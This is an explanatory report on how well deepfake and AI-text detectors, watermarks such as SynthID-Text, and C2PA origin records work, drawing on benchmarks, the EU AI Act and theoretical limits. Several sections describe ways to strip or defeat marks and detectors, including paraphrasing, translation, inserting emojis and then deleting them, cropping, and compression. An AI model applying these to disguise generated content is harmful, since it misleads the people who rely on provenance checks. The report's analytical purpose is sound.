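Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, measured how much worse detectors perform outside the laboratory. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-made. The files came from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service whose first users were journalists and fact-checkers. Human analysts labelled each file by tracing its source and looking for signs of manipulation. The researchers then tested three open-source detectors per medium, retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them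 again on the other 40%. They also tested 22 commercial models.

| Medium | Open detectors, original test data | Open detectors, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best open detector after retraining | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that detectors' AUROC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These are percentages of the original score, which was close to 1, so losing half of it leaves a detector at about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The individual video scores they publish imply a somewhat smaller drop, of about 41%, but two of the three video detectors still fell to chance.

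People mostly submitted files they could not judge, so the collection is probably harder to classify than a random sample of what circulates. The researchers also removed images and videos without realistic faces. The results describe disputed files, which are the ones people most want a detector for.

One cause of the fall is that new generators leave different traces. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) found that detectors trained on one GAN usually worked on other GANs, which share parts of its design, but did much worse on diffusion models. Chandra and colleagues saw the same problem in video, where two of their detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models. Retraining on a collection that included such clips reduced the gap to 5.4%. A detector tends to classify a file as real when it finds none of the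 traces it was trained to detect, so new generators mainly cause it to miss fakes.

The other main cause is the compression and resizing a file goes through on its way to the viewer. Compression saves space by discarding fine detail, which is where many traces are, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels. Social media platforms routinely do both. In the 2023 tests, most detectors did no better than chance on compressed and resized pictures from unfamiliar commercial generators.

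*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes that had spread on social media. Both the fakes and the real items differed from laboratory material in their frequency patterns. Adding more compression, blur or rotation changed most detectors' AUROCs by less than 10%, probably because most of the degradation had already happened on the platforms.

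A forger can also damage a file deliberately. Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, ran a competition on this threat, with face-swapped images and kinds of damage that the entrants did not know in advance. Gushchin and colleagues ran a related contest on fully generated images, using 42 generators and 36 ways of altering a picture, with up to five applied in a row. The leading entries in both contests combined several large vision models and trained them on damaged images.

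This robustness requires a lot of computation. The entry from Ant International, a payments company, used two models with 14 billion parameters in total and processed about 2.2 images per second on one A100 chip. That is roughly 190,000 images a day, so a platform that receives 10 million a day would need more than 50 of these chips to check them all.

### Images: open tools have fallen behind, the best commercial ones have not

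Most people who use an open detector download it and run it unchanged. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 versions of 16 detectors this way, on 12 datasets covering 291 generators. The best version averaged 75% accuracy and the worst 37.5%. Average accuracy across detectors fell from about 79% on generators from 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those from 2024. It was between 18% and 24% on three recent commercial-grade generators, Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7, which means the detectors classified most of those fakes as real.

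Average accuracy hides large differences between datasets. SAFE, one of the better detectors, was 99.8% accurate on one dataset and 3.2% on another, so its published score on a familiar benchmark would have been a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere. *DetectZoo* (2026) tested 15 image detectors on five benchmarks and likewise found that all of them lost much of their accuracy on Chameleon, a set of highly realistic pictures, where many did little better than chance.

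The decline continued with the generators of 2026. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the best detectors scored about 99 out of 100 on early versions of Stable Diffusion. None scored above 77 on GPT-Image-2, not even those the researchers had retrained on other generators.

Commercial tools do better, though not all of them, and often not at their default settings. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared five commercial services, seven general-purpose AI models that accept images, and 24 open detectors on the same 100 pictures, which were chosen to be difficult. The set included face swaps, stills from generated videos, and real photographs in which a phone's AI had edited a small area. Of the 100 pictures, 78 were no more than 256 pixels on their longer side. The median AUROC was 0.900 for the commercial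 services, 0.632 for the general-purpose models and 0.566 for the open detectors.

| Tool | Type | AUROC | Fakes caught at default setting | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 0.979 | 98.7% | 14.3% |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 0.923 | 35.4% | 0% |
| Hive | Commercial | 0.900 | 30.4% | 0% |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 0.890 | 83.5% | 9.5% |
| DRCT | Open | 0.866 | 35.4% | 9.5% |
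| Claude Opus 4.8 | General-purpose | 0.791 | 35.4% | 0% |
| Sightengine | Commercial | 0.702 | 25.3% | 0% |

Hive and Reality Defender rank pictures about equally well, but at the default threshold Reality Defender caught 83.5% of the fakes and Hive only 30.4%. Hive's scores separate most fakes from real pictures, so a lower threshold would catch many more. But to choose that threshold, a customer needs a set of pictures similar to its own that it already knows to be real or fake, and few customers have one.

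The false positive rates are much less certain than they look, because only 21 of the 100 pictures were real. A tool that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to about 13%. Deshmukh and colleagues also ran each tool only once. Their test shows which tools fail badly on hard cases, but not whether any tool is accurate enough to check millions of pictures.

Lin and colleagues found a similar spread in September 2025. Four of nine commercial tools reached AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.96 on political images, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.86. No detector from a university or a government programme exceeded 0.75. About 86% of the images were fake, so labelling every image fake would have been about 86% accurate, and only four of the commercial tools were more accurate than that.

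GPT-5 had the highest AUROC on these images, at 0.97. Lin and colleagues point out that paid AI models of this kind can look up information online. Journalists or fact-checkers had already checked the political fakes in the database, so GPT-5 may have found reports about some of them. Searching for such reports would work well for exposing a famous fake, but would not help with a new picture of a private person.

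The highest score for a commercial image detector was 0.90 in the tests of late 2024, 0.96 in September 2025 and 0.98 in July 2026. These figures show that the best services have so far avoided the collapse seen in open tools, but they don't prove that commercial detection has improved, because the pictures and the tools differed each time.

### Video: weaker results, even from paid tools

The clearest test on recent video comes from Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*. They took 271 real clips of a single person speaking, had an AI model describe each clip, and used the descriptions to make matching fakes with seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. For some generators they also supplied the first frame of the real clip. Because the fakes matched the real clips, a detector could not succeed by recognising subjects or settings typical of fakes. Every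 clip lasted five seconds and had no sound.

Of nine published detectors tested without retraining, the best, GenD-PE, had an AUROC of 0.697, compared with 0.899 on Celeb-DF++, a slightly older collection of face swaps and animated faces. A detector that had led on the older collection with 0.943 scored 0.498, no better than guessing.

Some results were worse than guessing. One detector, Effort, had an AUROC of 0.136 on clips from Grok Imagine, which means that it rated the fake as more genuine than the real clip in about 86% of pairs. Reversing its scores would have raised the AUROC to 0.864. But on clips that another generator had made from text, reversing them would have lowered it from 0.688 to 0.312. An operator who does not know which generator made a clip cannot tell whether to reverse the score.

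All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated faces published in 2019. Their low scores therefore reflect old training data as much as the limits of detection. Shykula and colleagues did not test commercial tools.

Commercial video detectors had modest results in other researchers' tests. The best one on Deepfake-Eval-2024 had an AUROC of 0.79. Nine months later, Hive was the best of three on the political videos, with 0.78, while GPT-5 had 0.85. Hive missed about two thirds of the fake videos at its default setting. All three detectors were less accurate than a program that called every video fake.

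Detectors also struggle with videos that mix real and fake content. Chandra and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 31% on videos where only some of the faces were fake. Retraining reduced that gap to about 17%, but it widened the gap from 17% to 35% on videos where something other than a face had been changed.

The generated videos that people find most convincing are also hard for software to detect. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) started with 16,038 generated videos of events such as disasters and kept the 633 that five reviewers in turn all took for real. When detectors scored these videos and matching real ones, the resulting ranking was almost random, and the detectors caught few of the generated videos at a false positive rate of 5%. About 4% of the videos passed all five reviewers, but someone who wants to deceive the public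 can generate many versions and post the best.

Open detectors' scores on video are therefore falling. The two available scores for commercial detectors are nearly the same, and both predate the release of six of the seven generators in DF26.

### Audio: good scores on uncertain labels

Open audio detectors' scores fell further than any others in Deepfake-Eval-2024, from almost perfect to between 0.43 and 0.58. These scores also recovered most after retraining, and the best commercial model reached 0.93. On these figures, fake speech looks easier to detect than fake video.

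The labels make that comparison unreliable. A skilled impersonator can sound as odd as a machine, and analysts often could not find the original recording. In those cases, they labelled a clip fake only if they heard signs of manipulation and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it. Commercial detectors therefore helped determine some of the labels used to score them, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the detectors' strong performance.

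Even retrained detectors were about 7% less accurate on speech in languages other than English. Background music lowered their accuracy by about 18% and raised the share of fakes they missed by 26%. Anyone can add music to a recording, and makers of deepfakes commonly do.

Detecting a cloned voice on a phone call differs from checking a posted clip because the detector has to work during the call and on audio degraded by the phone line. Deepfake-Eval-2024 doesn't test these conditions. It also predates the voice generators of 2025 and 2026, so it shows that open audio detectors had become much less effective by 2024, but not how they have performed since.

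### Text: an easy trace to rewrite

Text has no pixels or sound wave, so a detector must rely on the words. One common method feeds the passage to a language model and measures how predictable each word was. The usual summary is perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

N is the number of tokens, and p_i is the probability that the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4. At 0.05, it would be 20. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because the system that wrote it favoured likely words, and similar models assign similar probabilities to words.

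Perplexity is an average, so it is less reliable for short passages. As a rough rule, a text must be four times as long to halve the random error. This seriously limits its use on scam messages, which may be only a few sentences long. Formulaic human writing, such as a standard contract, can look AI-made because it is also predictable. The other common method is to train a classifier on human and AI-written examples, as is done for images. It has the same difficulty with models missing from its training data.

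OpenAI released a classifier of this second type in January 2023. By OpenAI's own figures, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Rewriting weakens both methods because it replaces the words that the detector measures while keeping the meaning. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, a model that paraphrases whole paragraphs, and tested it against DetectGPT, a detector that checks whether small changes to a passage make it less probable. At a false positive rate of 1%, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of AI-written passages before paraphrasing and 4.6% afterwards.

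Both of these results predate the language models and commercial detectors now in use, so they cannot give a current error rate or show whether text detection is getting better or worse. Detectors will probably remain somewhat vulnerable to rewriting, since a person can always change the wording further. A good paraphrase also does little harm to the quality of the text, whereas compressing a forged image makes it look worse.

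### How well people do

People are not a reliable substitute for software. In an online game run by Microsoft researchers, more than 12,500 players made about 287,000 judgements about whether images were real or AI-made. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* that the players were right 62% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% if half the images were real. Pavão (2025) reports in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* that 165 people scored only 54% on a harder set of 120 real and Midjourney images.

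For video, Shykula and colleagues asked volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to label short silent clips as real or fake. The volunteers correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips from the DF26 collection. With equal numbers of each, their overall accuracy would be about 64%, better than the 50% expected from guessing. On two older collections, they caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes, and their accuracy on real clips was about the same as on DF26.

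The average again hides large differences between generators. Volunteers caught about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine and Wan 2.6, but only 25.2% of those LTX 2.3 made from a real first frame. They also called 24.0% of real clips fake, so they effectively could not tell the LTX clips from real ones. Software did relatively well on the LTX clips, with AUROCs up to 0.84. The traces that software detects therefore partly differ from the flaws that people notice, which is a reason to use both people and software.

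Training people helps a little. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* describes an experiment in which 30 minutes of instruction raised the accuracy of 32 US government analysts by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came because the analysts wrongly suspected fewer real images, which raised their accuracy on those images by 14.2 points. The training did much less to help them catch fakes.

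Experts with time and access to outside evidence do better. The analysts who labelled Deepfake-Eval-2024 searched for original footage and read fact-checkers' reports. Their team leader rechecked a tenth of their work and disagreed with at most 9% of the labels in any medium, mostly over whether to mark an item "unknown". Chandra and colleagues take this as a sign that a detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy, though no commercial model they tested did. But agreement between analysts who follow the same procedure does not prove that they are right, and their method is far too slow to check all of a platform's traffic.

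### What retraining recovers

If outdated training data causes much of the failure, newer data should fix it. Shykula and colleagues tested this by retraining GenD-PE on clips from one open generator at a time. The training clips were all official statements, a category with 71 real clips, and the retrained detectors were tested on interviews and casual videos. The table shows AUROCs for the four commercial generators, none of which was in the training data, and the mean across all seven.

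| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Kling 3.0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face manipulations from 2019 | 0.665 | 0.766 | 0.883 | 0.710 | 0.760 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.968 | 0.956 | 0.931 | 0.699 | 0.823 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.885 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.506 | 0.766 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.743 | 0.655 | 0.723 |

Training on a small amount of data from HunyuanVideo made the detector good at recognising videos from three commercial generators absent from its training data, but it did not improve detection of Kling videos. Training on LTX lowered its average performance, and training on Wan 2.2 did not help with Wan 2.6, which comes from the same company. Developers therefore can't assume that training a detector on an older or related generator will prepare it for a new one.

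Training a detector on examples from several generators is safer than training it on one. *SciFigDetect* (2026) tested detectors on AI-made scientific figures, and the best existing tool was 53.7% accurate. Detectors trained on figures from either GPT or Google's Nano Banana often failed on figures from the other, but the best detector trained on both reached 95.6% accuracy. In *REALIS* (2026), image detectors trained on a range of generators did about as well on generators left out of training (an average AUROC of 0.870 on the validation images) as on those included (0.864).

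Training data can matter as much as the detector's design. Ren and colleagues compared three copies of one detector, AIDE, that differed only in their training images. The copies' average accuracy ranged from 57% to 66%. Chandra and colleagues' retrained open detectors came close to the commercial ones on video and audio, and they suggest that the vendors' advantage may lie mainly in better training data. If so, customers are largely paying vendors to keep collecting new fakes.

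Retraining worked less well for images in Deepfake-Eval-2024, where the best open detector reached only 0.73 and one learned to label every image fake. The paper attributes this to the small number of training images. The retrained detectors also had an advantage that detectors lack in real use, because their training and test files came from the same year and the same sources. In practice, a developer must first obtain samples from a new generator, and until then the detector can rely only on features that generator shares with older ones. Samples are quick to get from a public service that anyone can pay to use, but a developer may never get them from a model that someone has altered and keeps private.

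## What do watermarks and signed origin records add?

Passive detectors rely on accidental traces, which change from one generator to the next. A company that deliberately marks its own output avoids this problem, because it knows what to look for and can use the same mark in its next model. It can also calculate how often its check will flag unmarked content by chance. But users of an open-weight model can switch marking off, which leaves no mark to detect.

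### How a text watermark works

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised the simplest text watermark while working at OpenAI in 2022 and described it that year in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Normally the software around a language model uses random numbers to pick each token according to the model's probabilities. Aaronson's scheme keeps those probabilities but replaces the random numbers with numbers that only look random.

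To get these numbers, the software combines the last few tokens with a secret key and feeds the result into a cryptographic function. The function returns a number r_i between 0 and 1 for every candidate token i. Anyone who has the key and the same preceding tokens can compute the same numbers again, while to everyone else they look random. The rule, as Aaronson explained it on the podcast AXRP (2023), is to pick the token with the largest value of

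r_i^(1/p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i.

Suppose that after "The path was steep and" the model gives "narrow" a probability of 0.6 and "rocky" 0.4, and that the key produces 0.5 for "narrow" and 0.7 for "rocky". Then 0.5^(1/0.6) is 0.31 and 0.7^(1/0.4) is 0.41, so the software writes "rocky", which has the higher result. The key would produce different numbers after different preceding words, and the software might then write "narrow". A word with a probability of 0.001 would need a number above 0.999 to be chosen over "rocky", so the rule almost never selects a word that the model rates as very unlikely.

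The exponent keeps the choice fair. The token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i) is also the one with the smallest −ln(r_i)/p_i. If r_i is uniformly random, this quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p_i. Among several such events, the probability that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is 1 here. Token i is therefore chosen with probability exactly p_i, as it would be without the watermark. *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method* (Fu, 2024) shows that the rule is equivalent to the Gumbel-max trick, a standard sampling method.

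### Scoring a passage

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model. For each token in the text it recomputes that token's number r and adds up

S = Σ ln(1/(1 − r))

A token with r = 0.5 adds 0.69 to the score, and one with r = 0.95 adds 3.0. If the writer did not use the key, the r values are uniformly random, and each token adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A passage of n tokens scores about n, with a standard deviation of √n.

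Marked text scores higher because the software favoured tokens with high numbers, and the increase depends on how much choice the model had. When only one continuation is possible, the average contribution stays at 1. When two tokens are equally likely, the software takes the one with the higher number, which raises the average to 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. With four, the average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. If six in ten tokens in a passage are chosen from two equally likely candidates and the rest have only one possible continuation, the passage averages 1.3 per token.

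The detector then measures how many standard deviations the score lies above what unmarked text would get:

z = (S − n)/√n

The table treats each word as one token and assumes that marked text averages 1.3.

| Words | Expected score, unmarked | Expected score, marked | Standard deviation | z for marked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 130 | 10 | 3 |
| 400 | 400 | 520 | 20 | 6 |

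Under the exact distribution of scores, an unmarked 400-word passage has about a 1 in 50 million chance of reaching a z of 6. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* that the score of unmarked text follows a gamma distribution, which produces very high scores more often than a normal one. A normal distribution would give a chance of about 1 in 15 for a z of 1.5 and 1 in a billion for a z of 6, which underestimates the chance of the higher score.

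Repetition causes a larger error. The same few tokens always produce the same number, so a repeated phrase that happens to score highly adds to the total every time it appears. Fernandez and colleagues ran a million checks on unmarked Wikipedia passages and found far more false positives than the normal approximation predicts. One passage full of repeated formatting scored so highly under a related watermark that the standard test gave a probability of 10^−21 of getting such a score by chance. Using exact distributions and counting each combination of context and token only once made the false positive rate match the theory almost exactly.

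As with perplexity, detection improves slowly with length. If the average falls from 1.3 to 1.15, a passage must be four times as long to reach the same z. Aaronson proved more generally that the number of tokens required grows with 1/δ² × log(1/α), where α is the acceptable chance of error and δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the model's token choices are. A list of the first 200 prime numbers has almost no entropy, so it can carry almost no watermark.

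A 25-word scam message gives a z-score of about 1.5, which is useless on its own. But a platform with 16 different messages from the same sender can test all 400 words together, which gives a z-score of about 6. Sixteen copies of one message would not help, because the detector should count repeated phrases only once.

### Removing or forging the mark

In the prototype, each token's score depended on that token and the four before it, so changing one word could spoil up to five scores. The watermark survives a few scattered edits or reordered paragraphs because most of these five-token groups stay intact. Shorter groups would survive more editing, but they recur more often, which makes the watermark easier to notice.

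Fernandez and colleagues tested watermark detection on text from a small language model after replacing 30% of the tokens at random. With one token of context and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the share of passages detected fell from 66% to 20%. In that setup, a token's score is preserved only if neither it nor the token before it is replaced, which happens 49% of the time (0.7²). With four tokens of context, the share would be about 17% (0.7⁵).

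In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson lists several easy ways to remove a watermark without editing the text by hand, such as having it translated, asking the model to put emojis between the words and then deleting them, or having an open model paraphrase it. He is more hopeful about watermarks placed in the meaning of a text instead of its wording, though a theorem suggests that, under plausible assumptions, no text watermark can withstand every attack.

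If a company published its watermark key, anyone could check a text for the watermark. But people could also use the key to edit a text until the check failed, or to add the watermark to something vile they had written themselves. Companies therefore keep their keys secret, and everyone else has to rely on them for checks.

### SynthID-Text, the version now in use

The text watermark in Google's Gemini, SynthID-Text, replaces Aaronson's formula with a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three rounds. The software first draws eight candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. The key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every candidate in every round. Each round pairs the candidates and keeps the higher-scoring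 one from each pair, choosing at random if they tie. The candidate left after the third round becomes the next token.

To check a text, the detector recomputes these scores for its tokens and averages them. Unmarked text averages 0.5. When two different tokens meet in the first round, the winner has a score of 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only if both tokens do. When both candidates are the same token, the winner scores 1 only half the time, so the match adds no evidence of a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Later rounds add less evidence because earlier ones have already narrowed the choice of tokens.

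In Google's tests, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's method in passages of equal length, especially when the model had few likely next words to choose from. It slowed generation by 0.57% on one small model. To see whether watermarking made answers worse, Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and compared about 20 million watermarked and unmarked responses. The thumbs-up share of ratings differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down share by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

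These results bear on an objection from the technology blogger John Gruber. When Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude in August 2026, he doubted that anyone could hide a detectable signal in the choice of words without affecting the meaning. Aaronson replied that there was never a single original text to damage, since the system would have picked one of many equally good versions at random anyway. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge a smaller drawback, which is that the watermark makes answers to the same prompt somewhat less varied.

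Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The company says the mark is sparser in factual passages and generally in code, where a different word could be wrong or break the program. Aaronson is more optimistic about code, because programmers can choose variable names, spacing and the order of many operations. Software that automatically standardises a project's code layout removes some of that freedom.

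Progress in AI may gradually weaken text watermarks. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to have fewer likely choices for the next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow these choices further. Each word would then carry less evidence of a watermark, so a detector would need longer passages.

### Marks in images and sound

A picture has more room for a mark because software can change many pixels by amounts too small to see. One program shifts pixel values in a pattern spread across the picture, and another measures how strongly that pattern is present. An audio watermark does the same to the sound wave. SynthID has versions for images and audio.

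An image watermark stays in a file when someone renames or copies it, and it can survive a screenshot. Cropping, resizing, heavy compression and editing can weaken it. Cropping removes part of the pattern and shifts the rest, so the detector has less evidence and may be unable to match the remaining piece to its place in the pattern.

Aaronson expects watermarks in a video's pixels to be almost as easy to remove as watermarks in text. A reader of his blog disagreed, pointing out that film studios' watermarks can survive someone filming a cinema screen, because a video has room to repeat the signal many times. Both could be right, since a watermark that survives ordinary copying may still fail against someone trying to remove it.

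### Signed origin records

Under C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the software that makes a picture attaches a record to the file. The record can name the company that issued it, the model and the time. The software also computes a fingerprint of the content and signs the whole record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature using the company's public certificate. If somebody alters the picture or the record, the fingerprint or signature no longer matches. Camera makers use the same standard, so a record can also support the claim that a photograph is real.

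A forger cannot produce a valid signature without the private key, but anyone can delete a signed origin record, and records are often lost by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, file format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can remove or break them.

| Mark | Where it is | What it can show | What destroys it |
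|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | In the choice of words | Probable use of one company's model | Translation, paraphrase, heavy editing |
| Image or audio watermark | In the pixels or sound wave | Probable use of a particular company's tools | Heavy cropping, resizing, strong compression, editing |
| C2PA record | In data attached to the file | Issuer, and often the model and time | Screenshots, format changes, many uploads |

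OpenAI puts both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark in its images because the two fail in different circumstances. A screenshot removes the record but may leave the watermark. The record provides details that the watermark lacks, as long as the file is intact.

### Why companies adopted marks in 2026

OpenAI had a working prototype of Aaronson's text watermark in 2022 but did not release it. By Aaronson's account, the company worried mostly that customers would dislike the watermark and move to a competitor that didn't use one. A law that binds every provider, like the one the European Union now has, removes much of that worry.

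Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that the content is artificial. The European Commission says the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". According to Information Age, the rule exempts very short text. Watermarks are hard to detect reliably in so few words, but the exemption also covers many scam messages.

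Organisations that use these systems have separate duties. They must disclose deepfakes, and they must disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Swindlers will ignore these duties, so the providers' marks matter more against deliberate deception.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and the European Commission counted 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI were not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show the authorities that their own methods are adequate. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*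 reports that the transition period for systems already on the market ran until 2 December. It is too early to tell how strictly the authorities will enforce the rule on these older systems.

OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to images in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface, and previewed a public tool for checking them. On 31 July it extended SynthID and the checking tool to audio, and on 5 October it announced that it was expanding the work to text in the EU.

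Anthropic announced its text watermark on 14 August and applies it worldwide because the company has no lasting way to restrict it to one region. Anthropic also attaches signed C2PA origin records to supported files that Claude produces. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 18 models, 14 of which now mark both text and files on Anthropic's own services and those of its cloud partners. Of these, Sonnet 4.6 may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly it picks words.

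Ordinary people can check pictures more easily than text. OpenAI's tool for images and audio is public, as is Anthropic's tool for reading C2PA records. But OpenAI offers text checks only to approved organisations, and Anthropic limits them to groups such as regulators, police, journalists, researchers and schools, plus businesses that must check their own output. Google also restricted access to its text detector, and Aaronson says this made the detector of limited use to teachers. Restricting access makes it harder for a cheat to test edits against the detector, but someone who receives a suspicious letter usually can't check it.

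### How marks have failed in practice

In July 2026 Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, and a preview of a tool that detects its invisible watermark, Content Seal. Meta said on its website that the tool could identify the company's images even after cropping. Reuters tested the tool on 40 images it had generated, according to a report carried by GDN Online. The tool verified all 40 originals but failed to verify 22 of them (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

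Because the test used only 40 images, the true failure rate for such crops could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. The test also did not cover lighter crops or SynthID. Still, people often crop pictures before posting them, so checks for a mark that fails this way will miss many images that nobody has tried to disguise.

A checking service can also give unreliable answers when the mark is present. In January 2026 The Intercept asked Google's Gemini chatbot to check for SynthID in a doctored picture that the White House had posted. Its first answer was that the picture contained signs of Google's AI tools, but its answer in the third test was that Google's AI had not made the picture. Because the answers came through a chatbot, they do not show whether the watermark detector or the chatbot was at fault.

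Even a readable mark helps the public only if platforms act on it. In March 2026 the publication Indicator audited how social media platforms label AI content. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models. However, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports significant gaps on many platforms.

*AI image (mis)labelling* (Liberman, 2026) cites a case in which Reuters found a watermark in a map from a presentation, showing that someone had made the map with OpenAI's tools. Watermarks will work best in cases like this, where someone uses a mainstream tool and doesn't think to hide it.

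### What a result proves

A positive watermark result is strong evidence that a particular company's system processed the content, provided the operator has set a strict threshold and kept the key secret. It does not prove that the system wrote it. Anthropic's mark, for example, cannot be used to distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Claude's translation of a person's essay carries the mark because Claude chose every word, even though the ideas are the person's. If Claude only corrects the punctuation, it may change too little for the mark to be detected.

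Like a passive detector's flag, a detected watermark is not evidence of harm. In the case of a sexual deepfake, the watermark can help show that the picture is fake, but not whether the person in it consented.

A missing mark proves much less than a detected one. The content may come from another company's model, an older model or a system that doesn't add marks, or someone may have removed the mark by editing. A passage may also be too short for a mark to be detected. OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns developers not to treat a negative result as proof that a person made the content or that OpenAI's tools did not.

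The Reuters figures show how weak a negative result can be as evidence. If half of 200 cropped pictures came from Muse Image, a tool that found 45% of those and never flagged any others would flag 45 pictures and miss 55. Those 55 would make up 35% of the 155 pictures it did not flag. The other 100 might be real photographs or images from other generators, and the tool could not distinguish between them.

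Neither result identifies a person. Anthropic says its watermark and key do not reveal the user, their organisation or their conversations, and OpenAI tells developers not to infer an account or individual from a check. This is partly a design choice, since Fernandez and colleagues show that a text watermark can carry a short message, such as the model version.

Identifying users this way would require more text. If a company gave each of a million users a separate key, it would have to test a suspicious passage against all of them. If each test had a 1 in 50 million chance of a false match, about 1 in 50 human-written passages would match some user's key. In the 400-word example, restoring the original odds would take about 760 words. The marks now in use identify only the company, so investigators need its records to find the account.

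## Do mathematical results rule out either strategy?

Better engineering has reduced some failures of detectors, watermarks and safeguards, but several theorems describe failures that no engineering can remove. How much each theorem matters in practice depends on whether real systems and adversaries meet its assumptions.

### The limit on passive detection

Suppose someone knew, for every possible text x, the probability that a person would write it and the probability that an AI system would. The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two sources are:

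TV = ½ Σ |P_AI(x) − P_human(x)|

TV is 0 if both sources produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. If people send three possible messages with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an AI system sends them with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the absolute differences add up to 0.4 and TV is half that, 0.2.

TV is also the largest gap between the two sources' probabilities for any set of texts. A detector in effect chooses a set of texts to flag, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. From this, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on the AUROC of any detector:

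AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 5.5% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of human and AI texts. Schnell explains in *Who Wrote This?* (2026) that even a detector given both sets of probabilities could only pick the likelier source of each text, and would be wrong whenever the other source had written it. Its average error is ½(1 − TV). A low false positive rate requires much more separation than a good AUROC does. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55, while catching 90% of AI text and flagging only 1% of human text requires at least 0.89.

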